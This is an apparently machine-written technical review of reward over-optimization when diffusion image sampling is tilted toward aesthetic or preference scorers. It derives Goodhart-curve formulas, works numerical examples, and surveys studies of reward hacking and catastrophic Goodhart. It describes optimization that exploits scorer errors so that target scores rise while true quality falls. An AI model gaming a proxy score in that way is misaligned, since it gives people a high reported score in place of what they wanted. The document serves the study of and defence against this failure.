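# Over-optimization of aesthetic and preference scores when diffusion sampling is tilted toward reward

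## Tilted sampling, the four scorers and how to read a Goodhart curve

Reward over-optimization can happen when someone steers an image generator toward pictures that an automatic scorer rates highly. The score rises, but past some point the pictures get worse. They become less realistic, match the prompt less closely or start to look alike. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where "reward" means the quantity a system tries to raise.

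A pretrained diffusion model (the base model), such as Stable Diffusion, imitates its training images, which developers mostly gather from the web. Users usually want something better looking than the average web image. To produce it, developers can use a scorer, a second neural network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict how much people will like the image. They can steer toward higher scores during sampling, without changing the base model's weights, or they can train the model further. Either way, they must choose how hard to steer, and the evidence on over-optimization concerns what happens as they steer harder.

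### Denoising and the midway guess

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each clean image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε in varying proportions:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + sₜ·ε

The network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture xₜ, given the prompt. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the network dozens of times, removing part of the estimated noise at each step. Most systems apply the same procedure to a compressed "latent" version of the image and decode the result to pixels at the end.

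The noise estimate also provides a guess at the finished image long before the run ends. Subtracting the estimated noise ε̂ from the mixture xₜ and rescaling gives x̂₀ = (xₜ − sₜ·ε̂)/aₜ. This result, known as Tweedie's formula, is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ. Early in the run, very many images could have produced it, so the average is blurry.

The usual scorers were trained on clean images, but a method that steers during sampling has to score half-finished ones. Most such methods therefore score the model's midway guess at the final image. How much that guess reveals depends on the step. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) followed several runs for one prompt over 40 denoising steps. Every guess scored low up to step 15, the better runs began to separate between steps 15 and 30, and the scores generally distinguished good runs from bad only after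 step 30. Scoring the guess also introduces a systematic error, because the guess is roughly an average of the possible final images, and the score of an average image differs from the average score of those images. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes the two usual alternatives. The first is to finish several runs from the same point and average their scores, which takes a great deal of computation. The second is to train a scorer that reads noisy latents directly.

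### The tilted distribution

Write p(x) for the probability that the base model gives to image x, and r(x) for the target score, the one to raise. (Both depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out.) Simply maximizing the score would ignore the base model altogether. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, start instead from a compromise that also appears throughout the work on language models. Among all distributions q, find the one that maximizes

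J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − α·KL(q‖p)

The first term is the expected score of images drawn from q. The second is a penalty, weighted by the KL coefficient α, on the KL divergence KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)], which measures in nats how far q has moved from the base model p.

The solution takes a few lines. Since r(x) equals α·log exp(r(x)/α), the score can go inside the same logarithm as p:

J(q) = −α·E_q[log q(x) − log(p(x)·exp(r(x)/α))]

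The product p(x)·exp(r(x)/α) does not sum to one over all images. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution. With λ = 1/α, this is

p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(λ·r(x))/Z

and the objective becomes

J(q) = α·log Z − α·KL(q‖p_λ)

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best q is p_λ, the tilted distribution with tilt strength λ.

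Tilting multiplies the odds of one image against another by exp(λ × the difference in their scores). At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 10 a half-point difference multiplies the odds by about 150. If the base model makes one image a million times less often than another, the two become equally likely once λ times the rarer image's lead in score reaches 13.8. This is how odd images that the scorer overrates can start to appear in samples. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, but multiplying every score by 100 is equivalent to multiplying λ by 100. Some papers write α explicitly, while others, including *Stitched Value Model*, absorb λ into the reward and write exp(r(x)).

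### The scorers and their scales

The simplest of the four scorers is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) presented as a filter for LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion web images with captions. It estimates the score from 1 to 10 that people would give an image, using a linear function of the image's CLIP embedding. CLIP is an OpenAI network that turns images and texts into vectors, placing an image near the texts that describe it. Schuhmann chose the linear version by eye, although more complex networks had slightly lower error. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) counted 428,632 training images. About 60% came from an online photography contest, 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, and the rest came from a small set of logos. The predictor never receives the prompt, so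 an image's score doesn't depend on whether it shows what the user asked for.

The other three scorers do take the prompt as input, and they learn from comparisons. People look at two or more images for the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training pushes the preferred image's score above the others'.

To create PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) built a free web application for generating images and logged its users' choices. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 of these choices, made by 4,375 people. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data company and obtained 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-and-text network, which processes the prompt and the image together, while CLIP encodes them separately.

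The Human Preference Score (HPS) exists in several versions, which differ in both backbone and training data. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP on 645,090 choices among the outputs of four generators and some real photographs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger backbone, the seven-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2-VL, and 1.17 million comparisons that include high-quality photographs and images from newer generators.

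The table gives each scorer's scale. The last column shows the percentage of human choices each scorer predicted correctly when Ma and colleagues tested them all on their own test set, where guessing would get 50%. HPS v3 had an advantage there because it was trained on the same kind of data.

| Scorer | Prompt as input | Typical values | Correct on the HPS v3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic | no | nominally 1 to 10; mostly 4 to 6 | 59.9% |
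| PickScore | yes | about 0.22, or about 22 | 65.6% |
| ImageReward | yes | around 0; averages per generator from −1.24 to 0.54 | 58.6% |
| HPS v2 | yes | averages per generator from 23 to 28 (0.23 to 0.28 without the factor of 100) | 65.3% |
| HPS v3 | yes | averages per generator from −0.24 to 10.55 | 76.9% |

Few images score near the top of the LAION aesthetic scale. About half of the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions score 4.5 or more, and roughly one in 3,800 reaches 6.5. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor over 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and found 177 at 6.5 or above and two at 7 or above. A steered model that averages 7 on this predictor therefore scores higher than almost all of those museum images. The aesthetic results originally reported in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the fine-tuning method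 DDPO, need extra care because they came from code with a bug. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) used figures obtained from DDPO's developers instead.

Tilt strengths for PickScore can't be compared without knowing which of its two scales was used. Kirstain and colleagues define the score as the inner product of the text and image vectors times a learned constant of about 100, but some code leaves the constant out. If two images score 22 and 23 with the constant, they score 0.22 and 0.23 without it. With λ = 1, tilting multiplies the higher-scoring image's odds by 2.7 on the large scale but only by 1.01 on the small one, which needs λ = 100 to produce the same tilt. The scorer learned to predict choices on the large scale, where a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers that image. HPS v2 has the same ambiguity, and λ can't be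 carried over from one scorer to another without a similar conversion.

### Ways of steering

Nobody can draw images from p_λ directly, because Z is an average over everything the base model could produce. Existing methods either approximate p_λ or aim for a high score in some other way.

Best-of-N selection is the plainest. It generates N finished images and keeps the one with the highest target score.

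Particle resampling intervenes earlier. It denoises several images, called particles, in parallel, and at intervals copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. In FK steering, a common version, the weight is the exponential of the change in a particle's estimated value since the last check. Tempering gradually increases the reward's influence over the run, so the blurry early guesses count for less.

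Reward guidance works on a single image. At each denoising step, it computes the direction in which a small change to xₜ would most raise the score of the midway guess, and moves xₜ that way by an amount proportional to λ. This requires a scorer with usable gradients. DAS, the method of Kim and colleagues, combines guidance with resampling and tempering.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that ordinary sampling afterwards yields higher scores. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) presents DDPO, which treats each denoising step as an action and uses a policy gradient to make the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. It needs only the scores. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* presents DRaFT, which sends the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps and into the weights. Neither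 method has a KL term in its basic form, so there is no λ to set, and the main restraint on the model is the decision to stop training.

### The Goodhart curve

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted this effect for language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized answers against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

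The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score fitted the formula d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but neither is the KL coefficient.) The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then held in a run of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a follow-up also on language models, found that the optimal KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

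For images, a Goodhart curve plots the target score and a check on quality against the strength of optimization. Over-optimization is the range where the target score still rises while the check falls. If both fall together, the cause is something else, most likely a problem with the sampler. If the check only levels off, the extra steering is wasted but does no measurable harm.

The vertical axis measures quality less reliably here than in the language-model experiment. Gao and colleagues defined their gold score as the truth, whereas image studies rely on human raters or on held-out scorers, which the method did not optimize. Scorers can share blind spots, and they can also become less able to distinguish between images. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of HPS v3 scores for a model's images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as reinforcement learning proceeded and the images grew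 more alike. A flat held-out curve may therefore mean that quality is steady or that the scorer can no longer tell the images apart.

Studies put at least five different quantities on the horizontal axis. Tilt strength λ is the most direct, but its units depend on the scorer. The KL coefficient α is the reciprocal of λ, so the tilt gets stronger from right to left on a graph against α. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the base model grows slowly with the number of samples. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, it is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.64 for four samples and only 5.9 for a thousand. In particle methods, adding particles at a fixed λ brings the sampler closer to the same tilted distribution without strengthening the tilt. Training steps, the usual axis for fine-tuning, mean little outside their own experiment because their effect depends on the learning rate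 and batch size.

KL divergence does not depend on the scorer's units, but it is a poor basis for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advise against using it to compare methods. Their two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. For images, too, it is fairer to compare methods at equal target score.

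Over-optimization can reduce image quality, prompt fidelity and diversity, and each needs a separate check. Image quality covers realism, detail and freedom from artifacts. Prompt fidelity is most at risk when the target is the LAION predictor, which has no access to the prompt. The tilted distribution gives up some diversity by design, because concentrating on high-scoring images narrows the range even when the scorer is perfect. A fall in diversity therefore shows over-optimization only when it exceeds what is expected at the chosen λ, and few experiments can measure that. Many experiments report only the base model and one steered setting rather than a curve. Two points can show that a measure has fallen, but finding where it began to fall takes at least a third setting in between.

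## What the mathematics predicts as the tilt grows

Three formulas would determine the shape of a sampler's Goodhart curve if the sampler could draw images exactly from the tilted distribution. Real samplers only approximate that distribution, but the formulas are still a useful baseline for distinguishing the effects of a flawed scorer from effects that only a flawed sampler can cause.

### Three rates of change

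Let E_p be an average over the base model's images and E_λ an average over the tilted distribution. The tilt gives each image the extra weight exp(λ·r)/Z, so the tilted average of any quantity g is

E_λ[g] = E_p[g·exp(λ·r)]/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(λ·r)]

Here g could be an image's true quality, its held-out score, or a marker that equals 1 if a hand has six fingers and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the fraction with respect to λ gives

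dE_λ[g]/dλ = E_λ[g·r] − E_λ[g]·E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(g, r)

The covariance is positive when images with higher target scores also tend to have higher g. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, while studying why language models agree with users' mistaken beliefs. The proof doesn't depend on the outputs being text, so it also holds for images. True quality therefore rises with λ while its covariance with the target score is positive, and peaks where the covariance turns negative. The subscript indicates that the covariance is taken over images from the tilted sampler, where it can be negative even when the covariance among base-model images is strongly positive.

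Setting g equal to r turns the covariance into a variance:

dE_λ[r]/dλ = Var_λ(r)

The mean target score changes with λ at a rate equal to the score's variance, which is never negative, so the mean never falls as λ grows. It flattens because the sampled images have increasingly similar scores. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how fast the variance shrinks for a score that depends on a single direction in the input. If the score has an ordinary rounded maximum, the variance shrinks like 1/(2λ²), so a plateau at high λ is normal.

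The third formula concerns distance from the base model. Since log(p_λ/p) = λ·r − log Z, the KL divergence is

KL(p_λ‖p) = λ·E_λ[r] − log Z

The derivative of log Z is E_λ[r], which cancels one of the terms when this expression is differentiated, leaving

dKL/dλ = λ·Var_λ(r)

When λ is small, the variance of the reward stays close to its base value, so the KL divergence is about ½λ²·Var_p(r) and roughly quadruples when λ doubles. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same approximation.

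All three formulas apply to each prompt separately. The covariance depends only on how a scorer ranks images for the same prompt, so its ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones has no effect.

If a share s of the images have a yes-or-no attribute, such as garish colour, the covariance between the attribute and the score is s(1 − s) times the difference in mean score between images with the attribute and images without it. The attribute becomes more common as λ grows whenever the images that have it score higher on average. A rare attribute spreads slowly at first because s(1 − s) is small, so it is easy to overlook in a test at low λ.

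### An example with three kinds of image

Suppose the base model produces only three kinds of image for some prompt. Ordinary images have probability 0.90, target score 0 and true quality 0. Good images have probability 0.099, target score 1 and true quality 1. Exploits have the remaining probability of 0.001 and a target score of 2, although their true quality is −2. Tilting multiplies the three probabilities by 1, exp(λ) and exp(2λ) respectively, and dividing each result by their total gives the new probabilities.

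| λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean target score | Mean true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 39.9% | 53.5% | 6.6% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 1.22 | −0.06 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 19.6% | 79.9% | 1.79 | −1.40 | 5.45 |

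At first, tilting mostly replaces ordinary images with good ones, so the target score and mean quality rise together. Mean quality peaks at 0.40 near λ = 2.51. The share of good images is still growing there, and the share of exploits is growing half as fast, but each exploit subtracts twice as much quality as a good image adds, so the two effects cancel. At higher λ, the additional exploits lower mean quality more than the additional good images raise it. Quality is back to its starting value by λ = 3.73, and between λ = 3 and λ = 4 it loses more than it gained in the whole climb. This decline isn't visible in the target score, which rises by 0.35 between λ = 2 and λ = 3, where quality peaks, and by 0.37 between λ = 3 and λ = 4, where quality falls.

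This scorer is much better than any real one by the usual tests. Its correlation with true quality is 0.91 among base-model images. It would pick the better image in 98.9% of random pairs that differ in quality, while the scorers in the previous section's table matched real human choices between 59% and 77% of the time. It errs on only one image in a thousand, but a strong tilt concentrates sampling on those images.

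The λ at which quality peaks depends heavily on how rare the exploits are. If they were ten times rarer, with ordinary images making up the difference, quality would peak at 0.73 near λ = 3.9. Someone inspecting 100 base-model images could hardly tell the two cases apart, because the sample would contain no exploits with probability 90% in the original case and 99% in the rarer one. A λ that is safe for one prompt, base model or scorer may therefore be unsafe for another that looks the same.

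Variety rises and then falls as the tilt grows. The chance that two images from the same batch are of different kinds is 18% at λ = 0, 55% at λ = 2.5 and 32% at λ = 6. Moderate tilting mixes the kinds more evenly, but strong tilting makes one of them dominate. The example ignores variety within each kind. KL divergence gives a rough idea of how much of the base model's range is left. A sampler that kept a random 1 in n of the base model's possible images would have a KL divergence of log n. By that standard, the tilt at the quality peak is equivalent to keeping a little under half of the range, and the tilt at λ = 6 is equivalent to keeping about 1 part in 230.

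The same arithmetic can also reverse a trend in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues give a case in which every output with some unwanted trait scores 1, while outputs without it usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. The effect of a small λ depends on average scores, so the trait spreads at first if those high scores are rare enough that outputs with the trait have the higher average. As λ grows large, the few very high scores dominate and the trait dies out.

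The variance formula also gives a test for samplers. If the mean target score in an experiment falls as λ rises, by more than chance would explain, the sampler is no longer drawing from p_λ, however bad the scorer is. It may have too few particles, so that resampling fills the batch with near-copies of one mediocre image. Or reward guidance may have taken steps so large that the base model can't turn the result into a plausible picture. The mean held-out score, however, can fall even when the sampler draws exactly from p_λ, because the held-out score is another g.

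### Why small tilts usually help

When λ is small, the gain in true quality is approximately λ·Cov_p(g, r), so any scorer that covaries positively with true quality on base-model images gives some improvement. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) compared the distribution tilted by an imperfect score with the ideal one tilted by true quality at the same λ. For small λ, the KL divergence between the two is about ½λ² times the variance of the scorer's error. Because the gain grows in proportion to λ and the discrepancy in proportion to λ², a Goodhart curve tends to show improvement at first, with the harm from the scorer's errors appearing at larger λ.

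Sargood and colleagues focused mainly on combining several scorers. They split the variance of true quality into a part that the scorers jointly predict and a remainder that they don't. No formula for combining the scores, however flexible, can bring the mean squared error below that remainder, so reducing the error further requires a scorer with new information.

They tested the idea on images by steering an ImageNet generator toward text prompts. Skywork-VL-Reward, a vision-language reward model with seven billion parameters, served as the true reward, and the imperfect scorers were HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP. For each combination of image class and prompt, they fitted a weighted sum of the four scorers using 32 images scored by Skywork-VL-Reward. In the main comparison, over seven such combinations, the mean true reward of unsteered images differed by 7.51 points from that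 of the ideal tilted distribution. Steering with the best single scorer reduced the gap to 2.57, and steering with the fitted sum reduced it to 1.27. Each method ran at the strength whose samples came closest to the ideal distribution. Finding that strength required scores from Skywork-VL-Reward, so the comparison shows how close each method can get when the best strength is already known.

### Reward maximization without a penalty

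The tilt is strongest when α is zero, where the objective J contains only the mean target score. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the best distribution is then a single image, the one that scores highest for the prompt.

The proof maximizes ∫p(x)·r(x)dx over all distributions p, with a Lagrange multiplier β to keep the total probability at one. The derivative with respect to p(x) is r(x) − β. If this were positive for some image, adding probability there would always raise the objective, so β must be at least as large as the top score. Where the derivative is negative, the optimal probability is zero. Some image must have positive probability, so β must equal the top score, and only images with that score can have positive probability. More simply, the average score can equal the top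 score only if all the probability is on images with that score. If several images tie, any mixture of them is optimal.

Jena and colleagues use the result to explain why dropout, which switches off random parts of the scorer during training, failed as a remedy. DRaFT's developers had tried it, and the outputs still collapsed even when more than 95% of the scorer was switched off. Averaged over the random choices, a scorer with dropout is another fixed scorer with its own top-scoring image.

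From this they conclude that reward hacking comes from the objective, not from flaws in the scorers. That is right about the loss of diversity, which would happen even with a perfect scorer. But for image quality to fall, the scorer must also be wrong near the top of its range, because with a perfect scorer the one surviving image would be the best possible.

The lemma also doesn't cover α above zero, the case that matters for tilted sampling. At any finite λ, every image that the base model can produce keeps some probability. As λ grows without limit, the distribution narrows to the highest-scoring of these images, in the same proportions as under the base model. In the three-kind example those are the exploits, and the KL divergence approaches log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. How quickly diversity disappears, and whether quality drops first, depends on the scores and the base model. The lemma also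 doesn't describe a network after a limited amount of training. Such a network can't represent every distribution, and it may concentrate on a few kinds of image for reasons specific to fine-tuning.

### When true quality has to fall

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) asked when a decline in true reward is unavoidable in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They replaced each proxy score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1, among the base model's outputs, and treated true reward as a function of u. Their analysis covers any family of samplers that steadily shifts probability toward higher percentiles as some setting increases. This includes exact tilting and also best-of-n, whose KL divergence grows only slowly with n.

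Their main theorem is that, as optimization gets stronger, the mean true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), and a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking. If true reward is still increasing with the proxy score at the very top of the proxy's range, more optimization eventually helps; if it is decreasing there, the mean true reward must eventually fall. The "inevitability" in the theorem's name therefore applies only when the outputs with the highest proxy scores have lower true reward than those just below them.

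The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers every bounded true reward. Adding a fourth kind of image to the earlier example gives a counterexample. One image in a hundred million is now superb, with a proxy score of 3 and a true quality of 1. Mean quality still peaks near λ = 2.5 and falls to about −1.4 at λ = 6. But the superb images begin to outnumber the exploits near λ = 11.5, and mean quality then climbs toward 1, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a rule about fixed functions to a function that changes with λ. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

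A tilted sampler starts from the base model, whose outputs cover the proxy's whole range. By the covariance formula, the initial direction of the curve therefore depends on the covariance between the proxy and true reward across all those outputs. Khalaf and colleagues' condition for the start of the curve also needs correcting, because it uses the slope of true reward only at the bottom of the proxy's range.

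Assuming a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues built an algorithm called HedgeTune to find it. The user generates a set of outputs from the base model and scores each one with both the proxy and the true reward. In practice "true" may mean a stronger judge that is too expensive to use all the time. HedgeTune then computes how the mean true reward would change with the setting and searches for the point where the rate of change is zero, by bisection or a similar method. For soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ·u), that point satisfies

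Cov(g(u), u) = 0

where the covariance is taken over the outputs that the method selects. This is the peak condition from the start of the section, with percentiles in place of raw scores. (A λ chosen for percentiles can't be used directly with raw PickScore values.) For ordinary best-of-n, the corresponding equation is ∫g(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹du = 0, which the algorithm solves for n.

Researchers tested HedgeTune on language models in two settings. In the first, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the highest-scoring responses. When the reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onward. In the second, they trained small proxy models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped, and scored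 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found the peak in true reward in the runs where reward hacking appeared. In runs where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no steering.

For images, HedgeTune's main weakness would be its calibration sample. In the three-kind example, a set of 1,000 base-model images has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. HedgeTune would then find a positive covariance at every λ and so no point at which to stop. If the set contained three exploits, the estimated peak would be near λ = 1.7 instead of 2.5. A calibration set has to be large enough to include the images that will dominate at the chosen tilt, or include images sampled under tilt.

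*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) also uses calibration to limit reward hacking. Its method combines several reward models as a weighted product of distributions, lets the user adjust the base model's temperature, and calibrates the weights. In the ImageNet test by Sargood and colleagues, the gap between this method's mean reward and the ideal was 1.98 points, which placed it between the best single scorer and the fitted sum of Sargood and colleagues.

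### Errors with heavy tails

How badly quality can fall depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. In the most benign case, true quality and target score are jointly normal under the base model. Tilting then shifts their averages but leaves their covariance unchanged, so mean quality rises or falls linearly, without limit, as the tilt grows. The gain is also linear in d, the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted for language models, d·(a − b·d), bend downward, so their proxy and gold scores can't have been jointly normal.

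Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, reached a similar result for a different kind of optimization, which keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. When the goal and the proxy's error are both normally distributed and the error has the smaller variance, the goal keeps improving without limit as the threshold rises, even though the proxy's correlation with the goal among the remaining outputs shrinks to zero. The proxy therefore loses its ability to rank those outputs, but selecting by it still improves the goal. They call this benign Goodhart.

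Heavy-tailed errors are far more dangerous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−c·t), as in a power law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some distributions have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while their KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors and true utility is light-tailed, these distributions may be no better than the base model.

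The construction moves a small amount of probability, c/t, onto outputs whose reward exceeds t. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the altered distribution produces these extreme outputs 1% of the time. This raises the mean reward by about 15, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 samples. The mean still rises by about 15, because the extreme rewards are on average a thousand times larger, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

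A KL penalty can't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity. Giving probability ε to outputs with reward t adds about ε·t to the mean reward, while the penalty is roughly α·ε times the logarithm of how much more common those outputs have become. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so for any α, a sufficiently extreme output adds more reward than penalty. Under a light tail such as exp(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and a large enough α keeps extreme outputs rare. A heavy tail makes Z = E_p[exp(λ·r)] infinite for every λ above zero, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the objective J has no maximum.

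Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would always find these distributions. They think it more likely that, with a fixed α, reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, and true utility might grow too. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises utility without limit.

Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models. A small one gave roughly normally distributed scores to random token sequences. A larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, did so for text written by a chat model, though the distribution of its scores on random sequences was harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly, but these were so improbable that producing such a sequence 1% of the time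 would require 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless observed clear over-optimization in language models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are dependent, so the features that cause errors in the reward also make the output worse.

If a heavy-tailed error is independent of true quality, selecting for extreme proxy scores eventually returns quality to the base model's average. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the largest errors occur on the worst outputs, and quality instead falls to its minimum. In their example, a somewhat lighter error tail even makes quality fall faster.

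Kwa and colleagues tested only language reward models, so their findings about tails may not apply to image scorers. PickScore can't exceed roughly 100, because the two vectors in its inner product have length one. When a score is bounded, Z is always finite and the tilted distribution always exists, so the unlimited version of the failure is impossible. The milder version is still possible. In the three-kind example, quality falls from 0.40 to −1.40 even though no score exceeds 2.

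## Direct sweeps of the tilt strength in particle sampling

Particle resampling suits a direct sweep of λ because λ affects only the particles' weights, and no gradient pushes an image toward something the base model would not make. In two sweeps from 2026, the images for each prompt grew more alike as λ rose. At the settings the experimenters chose for their main comparison, diversity had fallen by more than half, while the images scored slightly higher than the base model's on other scorers.

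### Converting published settings

Published settings are easiest to compare as λ, the log-weight an image gains per point of score. At λ = 10, a one-point lead in ImageReward multiplies an image's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The last column of the table gives the lead that produces the same factor at each setting. All but the last row come from *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026), which compares several samplers. The last row is the default in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

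| Sampler | Target score | Base model | Setting as stated | λ | Lead worth a factor of 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FK steering | HPS v3 | FLUX.1-dev | λ = 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 points |
| FK steering | ImageReward | FLUX.1-dev, SANA-1.6B, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | λ = 10 | 10 | 1 point |
| DAS | HPS v3 | FLUX.1-dev | α = 0.1 | 10 | 1 point |
| DAS | ImageReward | FLUX.1-dev, SANA-1.6B | α = 0.005 | 200 | 0.05 points |
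| DAS | ImageReward | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | α = 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 points |
| CREPE | ImageReward | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | scale 10 or 100 | 10 or 100 | 1 or 0.1 points |
| Lookahead guidance | ImageReward | several | λ = 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.002 points |

The same conversion applies to the other scorers. For the LAION aesthetic predictor, α = 0.01 means λ = 100, so an increase of 0.1 points multiplies a sample's weight by 22,000. For PickScore on its small scale (around 0.22), α = 0.0001 means λ = 10,000. This is equivalent to λ = 100 on the large scale (around 22), where an increase of 0.1 points again multiplies the weight by 22,000.

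How strongly a given λ tilts sampling depends on how much scores vary among images for one prompt. Zhai and colleagues report the base model's mean score and the average of the lowest score in each batch of four. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normal, the lowest of four lies about one standard deviation below the mean, which puts the standard deviation near 1.0 for HPS v3 on FLUX.1-dev and near 0.5 for ImageReward on SANA-1.6B. In FK steering, scoring one standard deviation higher then multiplies an image's weight by about 4.6 in the first case and about 130 in the second. Measured by λ times the standard deviation, λ = 10 on ImageReward is roughly three times as strong a tilt as λ = 1.5 on HPS v3, although λ itself is about seven times as large.

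### How FK steering works

Raghav Singhal and colleagues introduced Feynman–Kac (FK) steering in 2025. The user picks the number of particles K, the tilt strength λ, and the denoising steps at which to compare the particles.

1. It starts each particle from its own random noise and denoises all of them in parallel until the next check.
2. At the check, it computes each particle's midway guess at the final image and scores the guess.
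3. It multiplies each particle's weight by exp(λ × the change in score since the last check). At the first check, the factor is exp(λ × the score).
4. It computes the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². This equals K when all weights w are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.
5. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, such as K/2, it draws K particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and resets the weights to be equal. Otherwise it keeps the particles and their weights.
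6. It resumes denoising with fresh random noise, so that copies of one particle can drift apart.

The factors in step 3 telescope, so their product depends only on the last score. For example, a particle whose guesses score 0.2, then 0.7, then 1.1 gets the weight exp(0.2λ)·exp(0.5λ)·exp(0.4λ) = exp(1.1λ). If the last guess is the finished image, this is exactly the weight exp(λ·r) that defines the tilted distribution. Bad early guesses can waste particles, but with enough particles they don't change the sampler's target distribution. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights with an extra correction for samplers that also move particles along the score's gradient.

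Suppose four particles reach their first check with ImageReward scores of 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The table shows what happens at several values of λ.

| λ | Best particle's share of the weight | Effective sample size | Chance that all four survivors are copies of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3.6 | no resampling |
| 5 | 68% | 1.9 | 22% |
| 10 | 88% | 1.3 | 59% |
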